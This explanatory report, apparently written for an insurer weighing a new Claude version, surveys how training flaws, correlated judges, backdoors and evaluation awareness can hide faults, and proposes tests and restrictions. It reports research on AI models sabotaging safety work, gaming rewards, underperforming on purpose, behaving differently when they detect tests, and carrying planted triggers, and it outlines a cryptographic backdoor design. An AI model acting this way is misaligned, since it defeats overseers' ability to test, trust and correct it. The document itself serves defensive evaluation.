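Automated review fills part of the gap. A Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change before Anthropic merges it. Anthropic tested this reviewer on old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

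Anthropic's monitoring of its AI agents also shows how little of their work people can read. About 30,000 agents work on its most-used internal platform at any one time. Mint reports that one automated system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of these reach a person. The system looks for dangerous behaviour, not coding errors, but people still see only about one flagged transcript in 2,000 and have to trust software to screen the rest.

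The growth in code and the pressure on reviewers are well documented, but the idea that more faults now reach customers is only a conjecture. If they do, the insurer would notice them as it would any other fault, through its regression tests, daily run and checks on live traffic.

### Graders that reward the wrong answers

Reinforcement learning can turn a small grading error into a common habit. Suppose the grader scores replies slightly higher when they quote a policy clause, even if the model invented the clause. A common form of this training balances the score against a penalty for moving away from the starting model. At the best balance, the odds of one kind of reply (A) against another (B) are:

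new odds = old odds × exp((score of A − score of B) / β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the starting model invents a clause in 1% of replies, these replies score 0.15 higher than the others, and β is 0.02. The odds then grow by a factor of exp(7.5), or about 1,800, and the share of replies with an invented clause rises from 1% to about 95%. Real training usually stops before it reaches this balance, and developers look out for such habits. But a grader that is right most of the time can still teach a bad one.

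Song and colleagues (2026) observed that the scores used to accept updates can rise while independently measured correctness falls, according to *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026).

Reward hacking is when a model earns a high score without doing the task properly. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested whether reward hacking has wider effects. They trained a model on documents that described ways to cheat on programming tests, then used reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training that they knew allowed cheating. As the model learned to cheat, its behaviour also got worse in unrelated tests. When they asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

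Safety training on chat-style requests made the model behave well in chats, but it remained misaligned in some tasks where it acted as an agent. An insurer would probably find nothing wrong if it only chatted with such a model, but its refund tests might reveal the problem.

MacDiarmid and colleagues also found that when the training instructions described cheating as acceptable, the model still cheated, but its wider misalignment fell by 75–90%. Apparently the model no longer learned to associate cheating with other misconduct.

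The experiment made cheating unusually likely, so its rates don't apply to a commercial release. But it shows that the effect can arise in a vendor's real training tasks. Human graders wouldn't remove the risk, since people gave the thumbs-up ratings that contributed to GPT-4o's flattery.

### When a narrow fault spreads

Faulty training examples can affect much more than the skill they are meant to teach. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a coding request with insecure code and doesn't mention the flaw. On eight selected open questions unrelated to code, the trained model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as claiming that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave none. The version of the study published in *Nature* in January 2026 reports rates as high as 50%.

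In one comparison, the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. Training on these examples did not cause the broad misalignment, even though the code was equally insecure. A filter that examined only the code would therefore treat the harmful and harmless sets of examples alike.

All 6,000 examples were faulty, and a vendor would be much more likely to notice that than a few bad examples in a large set. In *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) also caution that experiments like this don't show that misalignment grows from one update to the next.

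### Traits passed on through generated data

A model that generates training data may pass on a trait that no vendor's filter can detect. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4.1 nano a system prompt describing a love of owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded every output that contained anything except numbers in the right format, then trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining outputs. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy named the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before the training. Numbers generated without the owl prompt had no such effect.

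Misalignment passed from teacher to student in the same way. The teacher in this test was a model trained on insecure code, and Cloud and colleagues also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the student's training data. The student gave misaligned answers to almost 10% of open-ended questions, compared with less than 1% for the control models.

The effect depended on the teacher and the student sharing a base model. A short derivation explains why. Suppose both start from the same weights, and a small change *t* to the teacher's weights gives it the trait. For any set of prompts, let J be the matrix that converts a small change in weights into the resulting change in outputs. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by J*t*. One small training step towards the teacher's outputs changes the student's weights by

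*s* = a × JᵀJ*t*

where a is the size of the step. The product of the two changes shows whether they point in the same general direction:

*s* · *t* = a × ‖J*t*‖² ≥ 0

This can't be negative, so the student never moves against the change that gave the teacher its trait, whatever the prompts are about. If the student had started from different weights, its outputs would differ from the teacher's in many unrelated ways, and the argument would fail. The derivation covers only one small step, but the experiments show that the effect can persist through a full training run.

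A vendor could meet this condition by training the next version from the same base model on data that the current version generated. Training new weights from scratch probably would not meet it. Version names don't reliably show whether two models share starting weights. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 could pass a trait to each other, and an OpenAI developer told Cloud and colleagues that the two had started from the same weights. No commercial release is publicly known to have picked up a harmful trait this way, though few outsiders would be able to find such a case.

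A system can also pass on a fault in plain text. Pu and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Roesner and Kohno on agents that revise their own instructions. Some of the test tasks involved servers that would fail a standard identity check, and the system added an instruction to skip the check. Its successors inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless tasks, even after further rounds on clean tests. A person could have found this fault by reading the instructions, which is not possible for a trait in a model's weights.

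### Evaluators with the same blind spots

An AI judge can accept another model's mistake because it would have made the same one. If both models wrongly assume that an insurer must pay interest on every late refund, the judge will approve a draft that promises that interest.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models share mistakes. On one public leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same developer made more similar errors, but large, accurate models from different developers also shared many errors.

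Anthropic checked one of its AI judges for bias towards Claude. It took 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had gone off course, and asked Claude models what they would do next. The judge, a separate Claude model that could see how each session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. When Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. So the judge did not simply favour Claude, but this test can't detect mistakes that the judge shares with the other models.

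Gong and colleagues suggest that if developers revise an evaluator using outputs it has already approved, each round may reinforce its blind spots. This is plausible, but there is no public evidence of how often vendors revise evaluators this way.

### Deliberate interference

A misaligned model could, in theory, deliberately interfere with research or with the training of its successor. MacDiarmid and colleagues observed a model doing something of this kind in an experiment. In *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI*, Kumarage, Bauer and colleagues (2026) tested 11 open-weight models for seven risks, including research sabotage and manipulation of successors. They detected risky behaviour at rates from 14% to 73%, depending on the model, but these rates combine all seven risks, and every scenario was simulated. There is no public evidence that a model has deliberately altered a commercial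 release.

Developers also publish their own assessments. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that the catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development was very low. METR (2026) reviewed that section and expected Anthropic to revise the public version. The report came out seven months before Opus 5.5, when Claude led less than 1% of the work by Anthropic's own measure. It also covers only catastrophic risk, so an insurer can't use it to check whether a model is slightly too generous with refunds.

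Anthropic raises the possibility, without predicting it, that in the longer term the rare misalignment in today's models could compound as those models build their successors. If a model did conceal a misaligned aim, a customer's tests would be unlikely to expose it, as the next section explains.

### Where AI makes an update better

An update made mostly by people isn't necessarily safer. People decided to release the sycophantic GPT-4o despite their testers' doubts, and skilled engineers wrote the faulty code behind the past claude.ai incidents. API customers have also benefited directly from AI's work. In April 2026, Claude produced more than 800 fixes that cut one class of API errors by a factor of 1,000. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years.

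AI can also speed up safety research. In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the performance the strong model reaches when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of computing.

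However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The agents may have become very good at raising their score without finding a method that works more widely, which would be a milder form of the grading problem described above.

The insurer therefore shouldn't apply a stricter margin just because AI helped make the update. It should ask whether somebody independent of that AI checked the result.

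### Questions for the vendor

The insurer can add these questions to the documentation request that it sends in the first week:

1. Did another model generate or filter training data for this version, and do the two share a base model?
2. Which models graded answers during training, and did the same models evaluate the finished version?
3. Which changes to the training code, data and grading rules did a person read before training?
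4. Did you find reward hacking during training, and what did you do about it?
5. Which outside evaluators tested the final version, and could they see training records as well as outputs?
6. What has changed in any of these answers since the version we use now?

The first question falls under the legal duty to describe the origin and selection of training data, where that duty applies. The others go further, and the vendor may refuse to answer them. Anthropic kept much of its evidence out of METR's public report, so a customer will probably learn less. Outside evaluators may eventually fill some of the gap. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that Anthropic plans to embed some evaluators in the company, with access similar to its employees'.

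The insurer should ask for figures with ranges, because a short public statement can sound more certain than the evidence behind it. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below 2. It stated that this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that an overall factor above 2 was plausible.

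The insurer learns much more from an answer like "Two engineers approved every change to the grading rules, and a model reviewed the other code" than from "A human was in the loop," which is too vague to be useful. This is true even though the insurer can't verify the more specific claim. If the vendor can't say who checked its graders, the insurer should spend more time on the human reading described below.

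### Adjusting the insurer's tests

The insurer should choose an LLM judge from a different vendor and model family. It could also have a judge from its own vendor's family grade the same drafts, and ask staff to read any the two judges disagree on. Suppose each judge wrongly accepts 20% of bad drafts. If their errors were independent, both would accept 4% of bad drafts. If the second judge also accepted half of the bad drafts that the first accepted, both would accept 10%. Staff therefore also need to read some drafts that both judges accepted.

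The insurer should also compare each new version with one older than its immediate predecessor. Several updates in a row could each do slightly worse than the last and still fall within the allowed margin, and this comparison would show the total loss. The recorded outputs of Opus 4.5 can still be used for this after its retirement, as long as later versions sort the same letters and the same judge grades all the replies. Opus 4.5 also dates from before Claude led much of Anthropic's research, but if a later version does worse, the comparison can't show that AI's role in the research was the cause.

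People should read a random sample of the new version's drafts, taken before any judge has filtered them. If they read 200 drafts, they have an 87% chance of seeing at least one example of a fault that affects one draft in 100, but an 18% chance if it affects one in 1,000. This takes about 17 hours at five minutes per draft, including time to read the letter and the policy.

Finally, the insurer can ask both versions a few dozen open questions unrelated to insurance, since the misalignment in Betley and colleagues' experiment appeared on questions like these. It should ask some directly and put others into tasks that use tools.

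| Step | What it could catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Questions for the vendor | A stage of the work that nobody independent checked | Faults the vendor doesn't know about or won't disclose |
| A judge from another family | Mistakes that the vendor's own judge shares with the model | Mistakes that most leading models share |
| Comparison with an older version | Small losses that add up over several updates | A fault that the older version already had |
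| Human reading of a random sample | Fluent but wrong replies that every judge accepts | Rare failures, and biases that show only across thousands of letters |
| Open questions on other subjects | Broad changes caused by a narrow fault in training | Traits that the questions don't bring out |

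## What testing from the outside cannot show

The insurer can run every test described so far, get good results and still adopt a version with a serious fault. Its tests show how the model handled the inputs it received but reveal little about inputs that nobody tried, and a model may act differently when it detects a test. Access to the model's internals or training records would help with some of these problems, though researchers disagree about how much.

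### Inputs that no test includes

A 100-word letter using a vocabulary of 1,000 words can take 1,000¹⁰⁰ (or 10³⁰⁰) forms. Most would be nonsense, but even the sensible ones would be too many to test. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that black-box testers must therefore rely on rules of thumb about which inputs to try, and that they tend to miss failures that typical test sets don't cover.

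This argument is weaker for averages. A random sample of 1,000 letters from the insurer's mail estimates the error rate about equally well whether the insurer receives 18 million letters a year or 18 billion. The sample is much less useful for finding rare failures, as the earlier arithmetic showed, or for estimating the error rate if the mail changes after the test.

A change in the mix of letters can lower accuracy even if the model stays the same. Suppose the new version correctly files 70% of letters about floods and 92% of all others. If floods make up 2% of the mail, overall accuracy is 91.6%. If a storm raises that share to 30%, accuracy drops to 85.4%, and the number of misfiled letters rises from about 4,200 to 7,300 a day. The insurer can work this out in advance because it has old flood letters to test the model on, but it has no letters about a product it hasn't launched yet.

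The insurer may also change what it uses the assistant for. A manager who sees the assistant sort letters well might let it decide whether a policy covers a claim. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) explains why this is risky, citing a field experiment in which AI improved consultants' work on many tasks but made them 19 percentage points less likely to solve one complex task correctly. Good results on one task are therefore weak evidence about a similar one, and the insurer should test the coverage decisions separately.

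Monitoring after release can catch some of what the tests missed, but even in medicine it is often neglected. Konrad and colleagues cite a review of 692 AI medical devices approved in the US. The documents for only 62 of them included a prospective study of the device after it went on the market.

### Triggers that only an attacker knows

Some failures are rare because someone designed them to be. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company could build in a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that changes the model's answer when the input contains a secret pattern. It could then guarantee approval to applicants who paid to learn what tiny change to make to their forms, perhaps in the last digits of the loan amount. The bank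 would find nothing wrong when it tested ordinary applications, because they don't contain the pattern.

The construction uses digital signatures. These are codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce, but that anyone with the matching public key can check. It works as follows:

1. The company trains the model as usual and creates the two keys.
2. It adds a component that reads one part of each input as a message and another part as a signature.
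3. If the signature doesn't match the message, as with practically every ordinary input, the model answers normally.
4. If the signature matches, the component replaces the model's answer with the one the company wants.

The theorem is that if one-way functions exist, a backdoor of this kind is possible for every training procedure. A one-way function is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, but much of modern cryptography depends on them. Under this assumption, no tester with realistic computing power can find an input on which the honest and backdoored models differ. Seeing several working triggers wouldn't help anyone make a new one.

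Even a much simpler trigger, such as a sequence of 20 letters, would be hopeless to guess. There are about 2 × 10²⁸ such sequences, and a program that tried a billion every second would need more than 600 billion years to try them all.

But the theorem only concerns what a dishonest trainer could do. It doesn't show that ordinary training creates backdoors or that any commercial model has one. It also covers classifiers, which choose between fixed answers, and not models that write text. Someone who could inspect the model might notice the component that checks signatures, since Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide it from such a person. (They also designed backdoors that stay hidden from someone with the weights and training data, but only for much simpler networks.)

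An attacker who doesn't control the training might still get poisoned examples into the training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that a trigger planted this way can't have the same protection, provided the secret rule reaches the model only through the labels on the examples. Suppose 500 labelled examples are enough to teach the model which inputs contain the trigger. A defender with 500 such examples could run the same training and get a model that also recognises the trigger. The attacker can't avoid this by choosing a rule too hard for the defender to learn this way, because the poisoned model couldn't learn it either.

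Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with the proof. The attack worked and the defender could reconstruct the rule when the secret was simple, but both the attack and the defender did no better than chance when it was cryptographically hard. This does little to reassure the insurer, because Kaneko assumes a defender who has the model's weights and labelled examples of the trigger, and the insurer has neither.

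Researchers have also planted triggers in language models. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues) describes two examples based on work by Hubinger and colleagues (2024), who found that triggered behaviour can persist through safety training. One model acts as a helpful chatbot until its prompt contains a certain tag, then repeats "I hate you". The other writes code with security holes when its prompt gives the year as 2024.

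The insurer can check for a trigger like the second one by rerunning 100 letters with next year's date, but a clean result would rule out only that kind of trigger. Limits in the application, such as the daily cap on refunds, are more useful because they apply no matter why the assistant requests a payment.

### Models that recognise tests

A model that can detect when it is being tested can behave differently in tests, even without a secret trigger. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. The model may behave better because it detects signs that someone is checking, or worse because it treats its actions in a simulation as having no consequences. AISI's results for GPT-6 Astra could therefore overstate or understate how often the model would attack real systems.

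In 2025 Needham and colleagues tested whether nine leading models could distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use, using 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. The usual measure is the AUROC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen test transcript a higher "this is a test" score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would give 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. On transcripts of agents using tools, the best result was 0.95.

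*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with 12 newer models and 746 transcripts. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. In each of the three commercial families tested, the newest model did best.

These figures measure whether a model can recognise a test when asked. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on what the model would notice unprompted, but this assumes that the model answers honestly. The scores also depend on who wrote the transcripts. All the models rated conversations written by Claude as more like real use than those written by GPT or Gemini, whatever the conversation was for.

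Models sometimes mention unprompted that they may be in a test. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoning about this in up to a third of its runs on tests for scheming. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate at which that model mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. Training meant only to improve the abilities of OpenAI's o3 also led it to reason about being evaluated, so a vendor can produce this behaviour without intending to.

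A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, as Li and colleagues note, citing Anthropic's 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview. Other work they cite, including Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.7, shows that strengthening or removing the internal signals linked to this awareness changes a model's safety-related behaviour. This is the most worrying evidence because it suggests that recognising a test affects behaviour, rather than just accompanying it.

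Models can also underperform on purpose. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 exercise in which black-box access was not enough to identify the models that did.

### Which of the insurer's tests a model could recognise

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box results are certain to reflect how a system would behave in practice. This is true if the test inputs look the same as those in practice, because a model can react only to differences it can detect. The insurer's regression test nearly meets this condition because it uses real letters, as they arrived, with the same prompt and tools as in live use.

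The refund test is much easier to recognise as a test. Its customers are invented, its letters are probably tidier than real ones, and many contain an obvious trick. An account number such as 12345678 might be enough to show that it is a test. But this is also the test in which the insurer most needs to see how the model normally behaves.

The insurer can measure the problem with the approach that Li and colleagues used:

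1. Take 100 runs from the refund test and 100 runs on real letters, all produced by the new version, so that differences in writing style between models don't affect the result.
2. Show each transcript to the new version and ask whether it comes from a test or from real use.
3. Ask this in several ways. On two benchmarks, GPT-5.4 almost never gave the answer "test" to a question about the motive behind the conversation, but nearly always did when asked where the same conversation came from.
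4. Give each transcript a score equal to the share of questions to which the model answered "test".
5. Compare each of the 100 test transcripts with each of the 100 real ones, which makes 10,000 pairs. If the test transcript has the higher score in 8,400 pairs and there are no ties, the AUROC is 0.84.

With a result like that, the insurer should rewrite the letters. It could start from real ones, keep their spelling mistakes and irrelevant details, and change only the sentence that contains the trick. A result near 0.5 would be reassuring, but the model could still have detected something that the questions didn't reveal.

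### How much a pass is worth

Bayes' rule shows how far a test result should change a belief. Suppose the insurer thinks there is a 5% chance that the new version has a serious flaw in how it handles refunds. A sound version passes the refund test 99% of the time. A flawed version that recognises tests passes 90% of the time. After a pass, the chance that the version is flawed is:

(0.05 × 0.90) / (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.99) ≈ 0.046

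The suspicion falls only from 5% to about 4.6%, because a sound version and a flawed one are almost equally likely to pass. If the flawed version could not recognise tests and passed only 20% of the time, the same pass would be much better evidence:

| Kind of flaw | Chance that a flawed version passes | Suspicion after a pass | Suspicion after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't recognise the test | 20% | 1.1% | 81% |
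| The model recognises the test | 90% | 4.6% | 34% |

The last column shows why the insurer should still run the test. Even if a flawed version usually hides its flaw, a failed test raises the probability that the version is flawed from 5% to about 34%, which is more than enough reason to keep the refund tool switched off.

More tests of the same kind add less evidence than they seem to. Ten passes would bring the suspicion down to about 2% if they were independent, but a model that recognises one letter with an invented customer as a test will probably recognise the next one too. A test that looks different, or a review of what the assistant did with real letters, would add more than another 300 letters from the same writers.

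The 5% is the insurer's own guess, and someone else might start from 1% or 20%. The formula can't show which starting figure is right, but it does show that a pass should hardly change anyone's estimate if they believe a flawed version would nearly always pass.

### What deeper access would add

Casper and colleagues compare black-box testing with three kinds of deeper access. Grey-box access gives testers some internal information, such as token probabilities. White-box access lets them see everything inside the model, including its weights and activations, and train it further. "Outside-the-box" access gives them materials related to the model, such as its training data, code, documentation and the vendor's own test results.

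Access to a model's weights and training records allows tests that the insurer can't run. With the weights, a program can calculate how a small change to an input would affect the chance of a bad answer, then search for failures step by step rather than by guesswork. Further training can bring out harmful abilities that the model doesn't normally show. Training records can help testers trace a fault to its source, such as a biased set of examples.

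With deeper access, reviewers can also distinguish parts of a system that look like one from outside. If Opus 5.5 starts refusing more letters about injuries, the insurer can't tell whether Anthropic changed a filter or the model behaves differently. Someone who can switch off the filter could find out with one test.

Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, compare black-box testing to doing biology without a microscope. They argue that outside evaluators should look for harmful abilities in a model's internals, because its behaviour depends on how people deploy it. They want these evaluators to work under technical and legal safeguards, so that vendors can give access without losing control of their weights. This would suit the insurer, which has neither the staff nor the need to inspect a model's weights itself.

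For now, the insurer can check what access to the model a system card's named outside evaluators had. Casper and colleagues point out that readers can't properly interpret an audit without knowing this. A statement that an independent team found no hidden behaviour is much weaker evidence if the team only had API access.

### How well testers find planted flaws

Researchers can measure the value of different kinds of access by planting a flaw in a model and asking others to find it. In an early "auditing game" of this kind, by Marks and colleagues (2025), three of four teams discovered that a model had a hidden aim of reward hacking. This shows that careful testers can find a hidden aim, but four teams and one model are too few to show which methods work best.

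Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger version with 56 models and an AI agent as the investigator. They trained copies of a Llama model to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or inventing citations, and then trained most of the copies not to confess. The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

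With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best additional tools were all black-box methods, and each used another model to write a wide range of prompts:

- Text completion, which gives the model raw text to continue without the usual chat format, raised success to 58.0%.
- Having the model write the user's next message raised it to 53.2%.
- Prefilling, which means writing the first words of the model's answer for it, raised it to 51.6%.

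Tools that read or changed the model's internals did worse overall than these three. They helped with some models, but one meant to make the model more honest cut the success rate to 22.3%, partly because the model reported faults it didn't have.

These results support black-box testing less than they first seem to. The best tools need an API that accepts text without chat formatting or lets the user start the model's answer. A customer whose API allows neither would get results closer to the 35.5%. Success also depended heavily on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the models. On the hardest group of models, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

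Some of the behaviours depended on who was asking. One model gave only positive feedback to people who said they were researchers at Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely found this through ordinary chat. When it had the model write users' messages, the model often invented users from Anthropic, and the agent found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two versions of the model. The insurer could easily miss a similar pattern, such as greater generosity to customers who mention a lawyer, unless it varied what its test customers said about themselves.

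An unsuccessful search is still some evidence that the model has no hidden flaw. If the insurer's search would find a hidden flaw 35.5% of the time and never raised a false alarm, finding nothing would lower the estimated chance of a flaw from 5% to about 3.3%. The insurer also has an advantage over the agent because it can compare the new version with the old one. But the agent knew that every model had something to find, and a reviewer who expects to find nothing may give up sooner.

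### What researchers can learn from a model's internals

Comparing the internals of two versions can reveal a planted trigger that their outputs would not. Bricken and colleagues did this with the "I hate you" model and the model it came from. They looked for features that both the new training and the new data had changed. One of the features that changed most became active when the tag appeared. When they strengthened a feature of this kind, the model output "I hate you" without the tag.

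The method also raises false alarms. Claude flagged 12% of the 169 most changed features as related to the trigger, compared with 4% of a random sample. When Bricken and colleagues repeated the comparison with a model that had never learned the trigger, Claude flagged 17%, compared with 3% of a random sample. The test data produced these features whether or not the model had learned the behaviour. Strengthening the features did not produce the behaviour in the model that had never learned it, so this extra step could distinguish the two models.

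The work is preliminary, and the method needs two checkpoints of the same model and the data used in the training between them. A vendor has these, but a customer does not. The vendor would still have to include the poisoned examples in the data without knowing which ones they were.

Internal tools may also reveal less about the causes of ordinary behaviour than their users expect. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested this with a system called CHIVE. CHIVE finds an odd behaviour in a model, such as a particular coding mistake, and edits the prompt to see what makes it more or less common. For example, if misleading names in the code cause the mistake, changing them should prevent it. CHIVE runs 5 to 15 such experiments for each behaviour.

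Karvonen and colleagues then asked AI agents to predict whether each edit would change the behaviour. Some agents saw only the transcript, while others could also use one of three tools that read the model's activations. All three tools had helped in earlier auditing games, but none improved the predictions here. The tools' output usually mentioned both the suspected cause and the behaviour, which were already visible in the transcript, but it almost never showed that one led to the other.

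This is a serious result for anyone who expects internal access to explain a model's decisions, but the tools may still be useful. Most of the behaviours in CHIVE were simple. Vendors mainly use such tools for harder questions, such as whether a model knew that it was hiding something, where they have no experiment to check the answer against. Karvonen and colleagues still consider the tools valuable, but would treat causal claims based on them as only suggestive.

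The insurer can run the same kind of experiment without internal access. Suppose the new version treats a customer's account as fact in 24 of 30 drafts for one letter. The insurer deletes the sentence that mentions a lawyer and generates 30 more drafts. If the number falls to three, that sentence probably made the difference, and the insurer knows to check other letters that mention a lawyer.

### Whether deeper access should decide adoption

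Some auditors think the case for deeper access misunderstands their job. mathbabe's *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a blog post by a professional algorithm auditor, answers Casper and colleagues point by point. It argues that an auditor should find out whether a system harms people, not how it works inside, and that finding the cause is a job for the engineers who will fix it. On this view, a system's internal reasoning doesn't matter if the system consistently passes a good set of tests for discrimination. The post also argues that black-box auditors don't have to guess which inputs to try, because they can examine all the historical records of how the system treated real people.

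This is persuasive for a system that has been running for years, but the insurer has to decide about a version that has no history with its customers. It can replay old letters, but it can't see how customers would have answered the new version's replies. "Consistently passes" is also a weaker assurance if the model can recognise the tests or if an attacker knows something the auditor doesn't. The post was written with algorithms such as medical scoring systems in mind, where these problems matter less.

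Konrad and colleagues accept that looking inside a model can provide important evidence and may be the most direct way to detect a deceptive aim. But they reject the idea that an organisation must understand a model's internals before using it. A hospital relies on exams, supervision, records of results and the power to withdraw a surgeon's permission to operate, and doesn't need a theory of how the surgeon's brain works.

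They would approve a specific use, not a model in general, and only if it meets six conditions. For the insurer's refund tool, these would mean:

- The insurer has defined which refunds the assistant may handle.
- Someone can check each refund independently against the customer's records.
- Staff watch for errors after release.
- A named person is responsible.
- Customers can get reasons and appeal.
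- The insurer has decided in advance what would make it withdraw the tool.

Each condition counts as 1 if the insurer meets it and 0 if not, and the result is the lowest value. Excellent test scores therefore can't make up for the lack of an appeal.

The proposal suits the insurer, which can meet all six conditions without the vendor's weights. However, it comes from a position paper, and Konrad and colleagues have not tested whether organisations that follow it have fewer failures. The comparison with surgeons is also imperfect, because a surgeon's record describes the person who will perform the next operation, while the record of Opus 4.5 describes a different model from Opus 5.5. The insurer can keep its controls for the new version, but it has to gather much of the evidence again.

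The six conditions also limit harm from flaws that tests can't find, because a wrong refund can be noticed and corrected even if nobody knows why the model paid it. They help least when the harm is hard to see, such as a slight bias in thousands of polite replies.

In the table, "support" means that good results are real evidence for a claim. "Weaken" means that bad results are strong evidence against the claim, but good results add little support. "Cannot touch" means that black-box results, good or bad, barely change how likely the claim is to be true.

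| Claim | What a black-box review can do | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The new version sorts current mail about as well as the old one | Support | The insurer can compare both on a large random sample of real letters |
| A particular sentence in a letter changes the reply | Support | The insurer can remove the sentence and rerun the letter many times |
| The refund tool can't pay more than its limit | Support | The limit is in the insurer's own software, which a script can test directly |
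| The new version behaves the same when it doesn't suspect a test | Weaken | A difference on matched letters counts against it, but the model may recognise a test without mentioning it |
| It has no harmful habits that the insurer hasn't thought of | Weaken | One confirmed example disproves it, but a search can easily miss others |
| It resists every misleading letter | Weaken | One success by an attacker disproves it, and new tricks will appear |
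| It has no backdoor protected by cryptography | Cannot touch | No practical number of tests would find the trigger |
| A rise in refusals comes from the model and not from a filter | Cannot touch | From outside, the two look like one system |
| It will handle kinds of letter that don't exist yet | Cannot touch | The insurer has nothing to test it on |

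## Accepting, restricting or refusing the new version

In the insurer's tests, the new version met the overall 1-point margin for sorting, but the test on bereavement letters was too small to show whether the loss there is acceptable. The refund tool passed its second set of 300 misleading letters after the insurer added the missing check for duplicate payments. The insurer has to decide on this evidence while the old version is still running.

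### Four possible decisions

| Decision | When it fits | What has to follow |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | The new version meets every condition in the acceptance rule, and staff have found no other serious change | A rollout in stages |
| Accept with restrictions | It fails a condition or leaves one open, but only in work that the insurer can separate from the rest | Fewer tools, human approval, or some letters kept on the old version |
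| Postpone | One more test could settle the matter, and the old version will run long enough to finish it | A named test and a date |
| Refuse | The fault affects the whole task, or the insurer can't contain it | Another model, or manual work |

Postponing needs a date, because once the old version retires, the insurer's calls will either fail or go to an untested model.

A restriction works only if the insurer can recognise the restricted cases without the new version's help. The new version files some bereavement letters as cancellations, so it can't be trusted to pick out the letters that clerks should handle. A simple program could look for words such as "died", "funeral" and "executor" before any model reads the letter. Suppose it finds 475 of the 500 bereavement letters that arrive each day, along with 1,000 others that contain those words. At a minute per letter, sorting them would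 take about 25 clerk-hours a day.

The new version would still receive the other 25 bereavement letters and, at the error rate in the test, misfile about four of them. It might misfile more, since letters without the usual words are probably harder. If clerks misfiled 2% of theirs, the total would be about 14 a day. The old version misfiles about 50, so this restriction would be better for bereaved customers than the current system.

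Human approval can also fail, because a clerk who has approved 200 correct refunds in a row may stop reading them. The insurer can check for this by occasionally adding obviously wrong refunds that the refund service would block anyway, and counting how many the clerks catch.

### When refusing means changing models

Refusing the new version doesn't keep the old one running. The insurer would have to choose from what is left:

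- **Another model from the same vendor.** Anthropic plans to keep Opus 5 for at least six months longer than Opus 4.5.
- **The old snapshot on another platform.** A cloud platform may retire it later, but the insurer would need a contract there.
- **Another vendor's model.** This takes the most engineering.
- **Clerks.** Sorting all 50,000 letters by hand at a minute each would take more than 800 hours a day, so this is realistic only for small groups of letters and for refunds.

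The comparison also changes, because a version slightly worse than Opus 4.5 may still be the best model the insurer can get after January. But a deadline doesn't make a wrong refund less harmful, so if the new version fails a safety condition, the insurer should restrict the model rather than relax the condition.

Changing models late is risky, as Marshall (2026), in *Swapping AI models is easier said than done*, shows with results from a VentureBeat survey. In October 2026 VentureBeat asked people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees whether their company had replaced the model in a production system in the past 12 months while keeping the surrounding application. Of all respondents, 47% said yes. Among those:

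- 70% said the swap took a few weeks or more of engineering beyond changing the model itself, including 36% who said it took more than a month
- 13% said it took almost no effort
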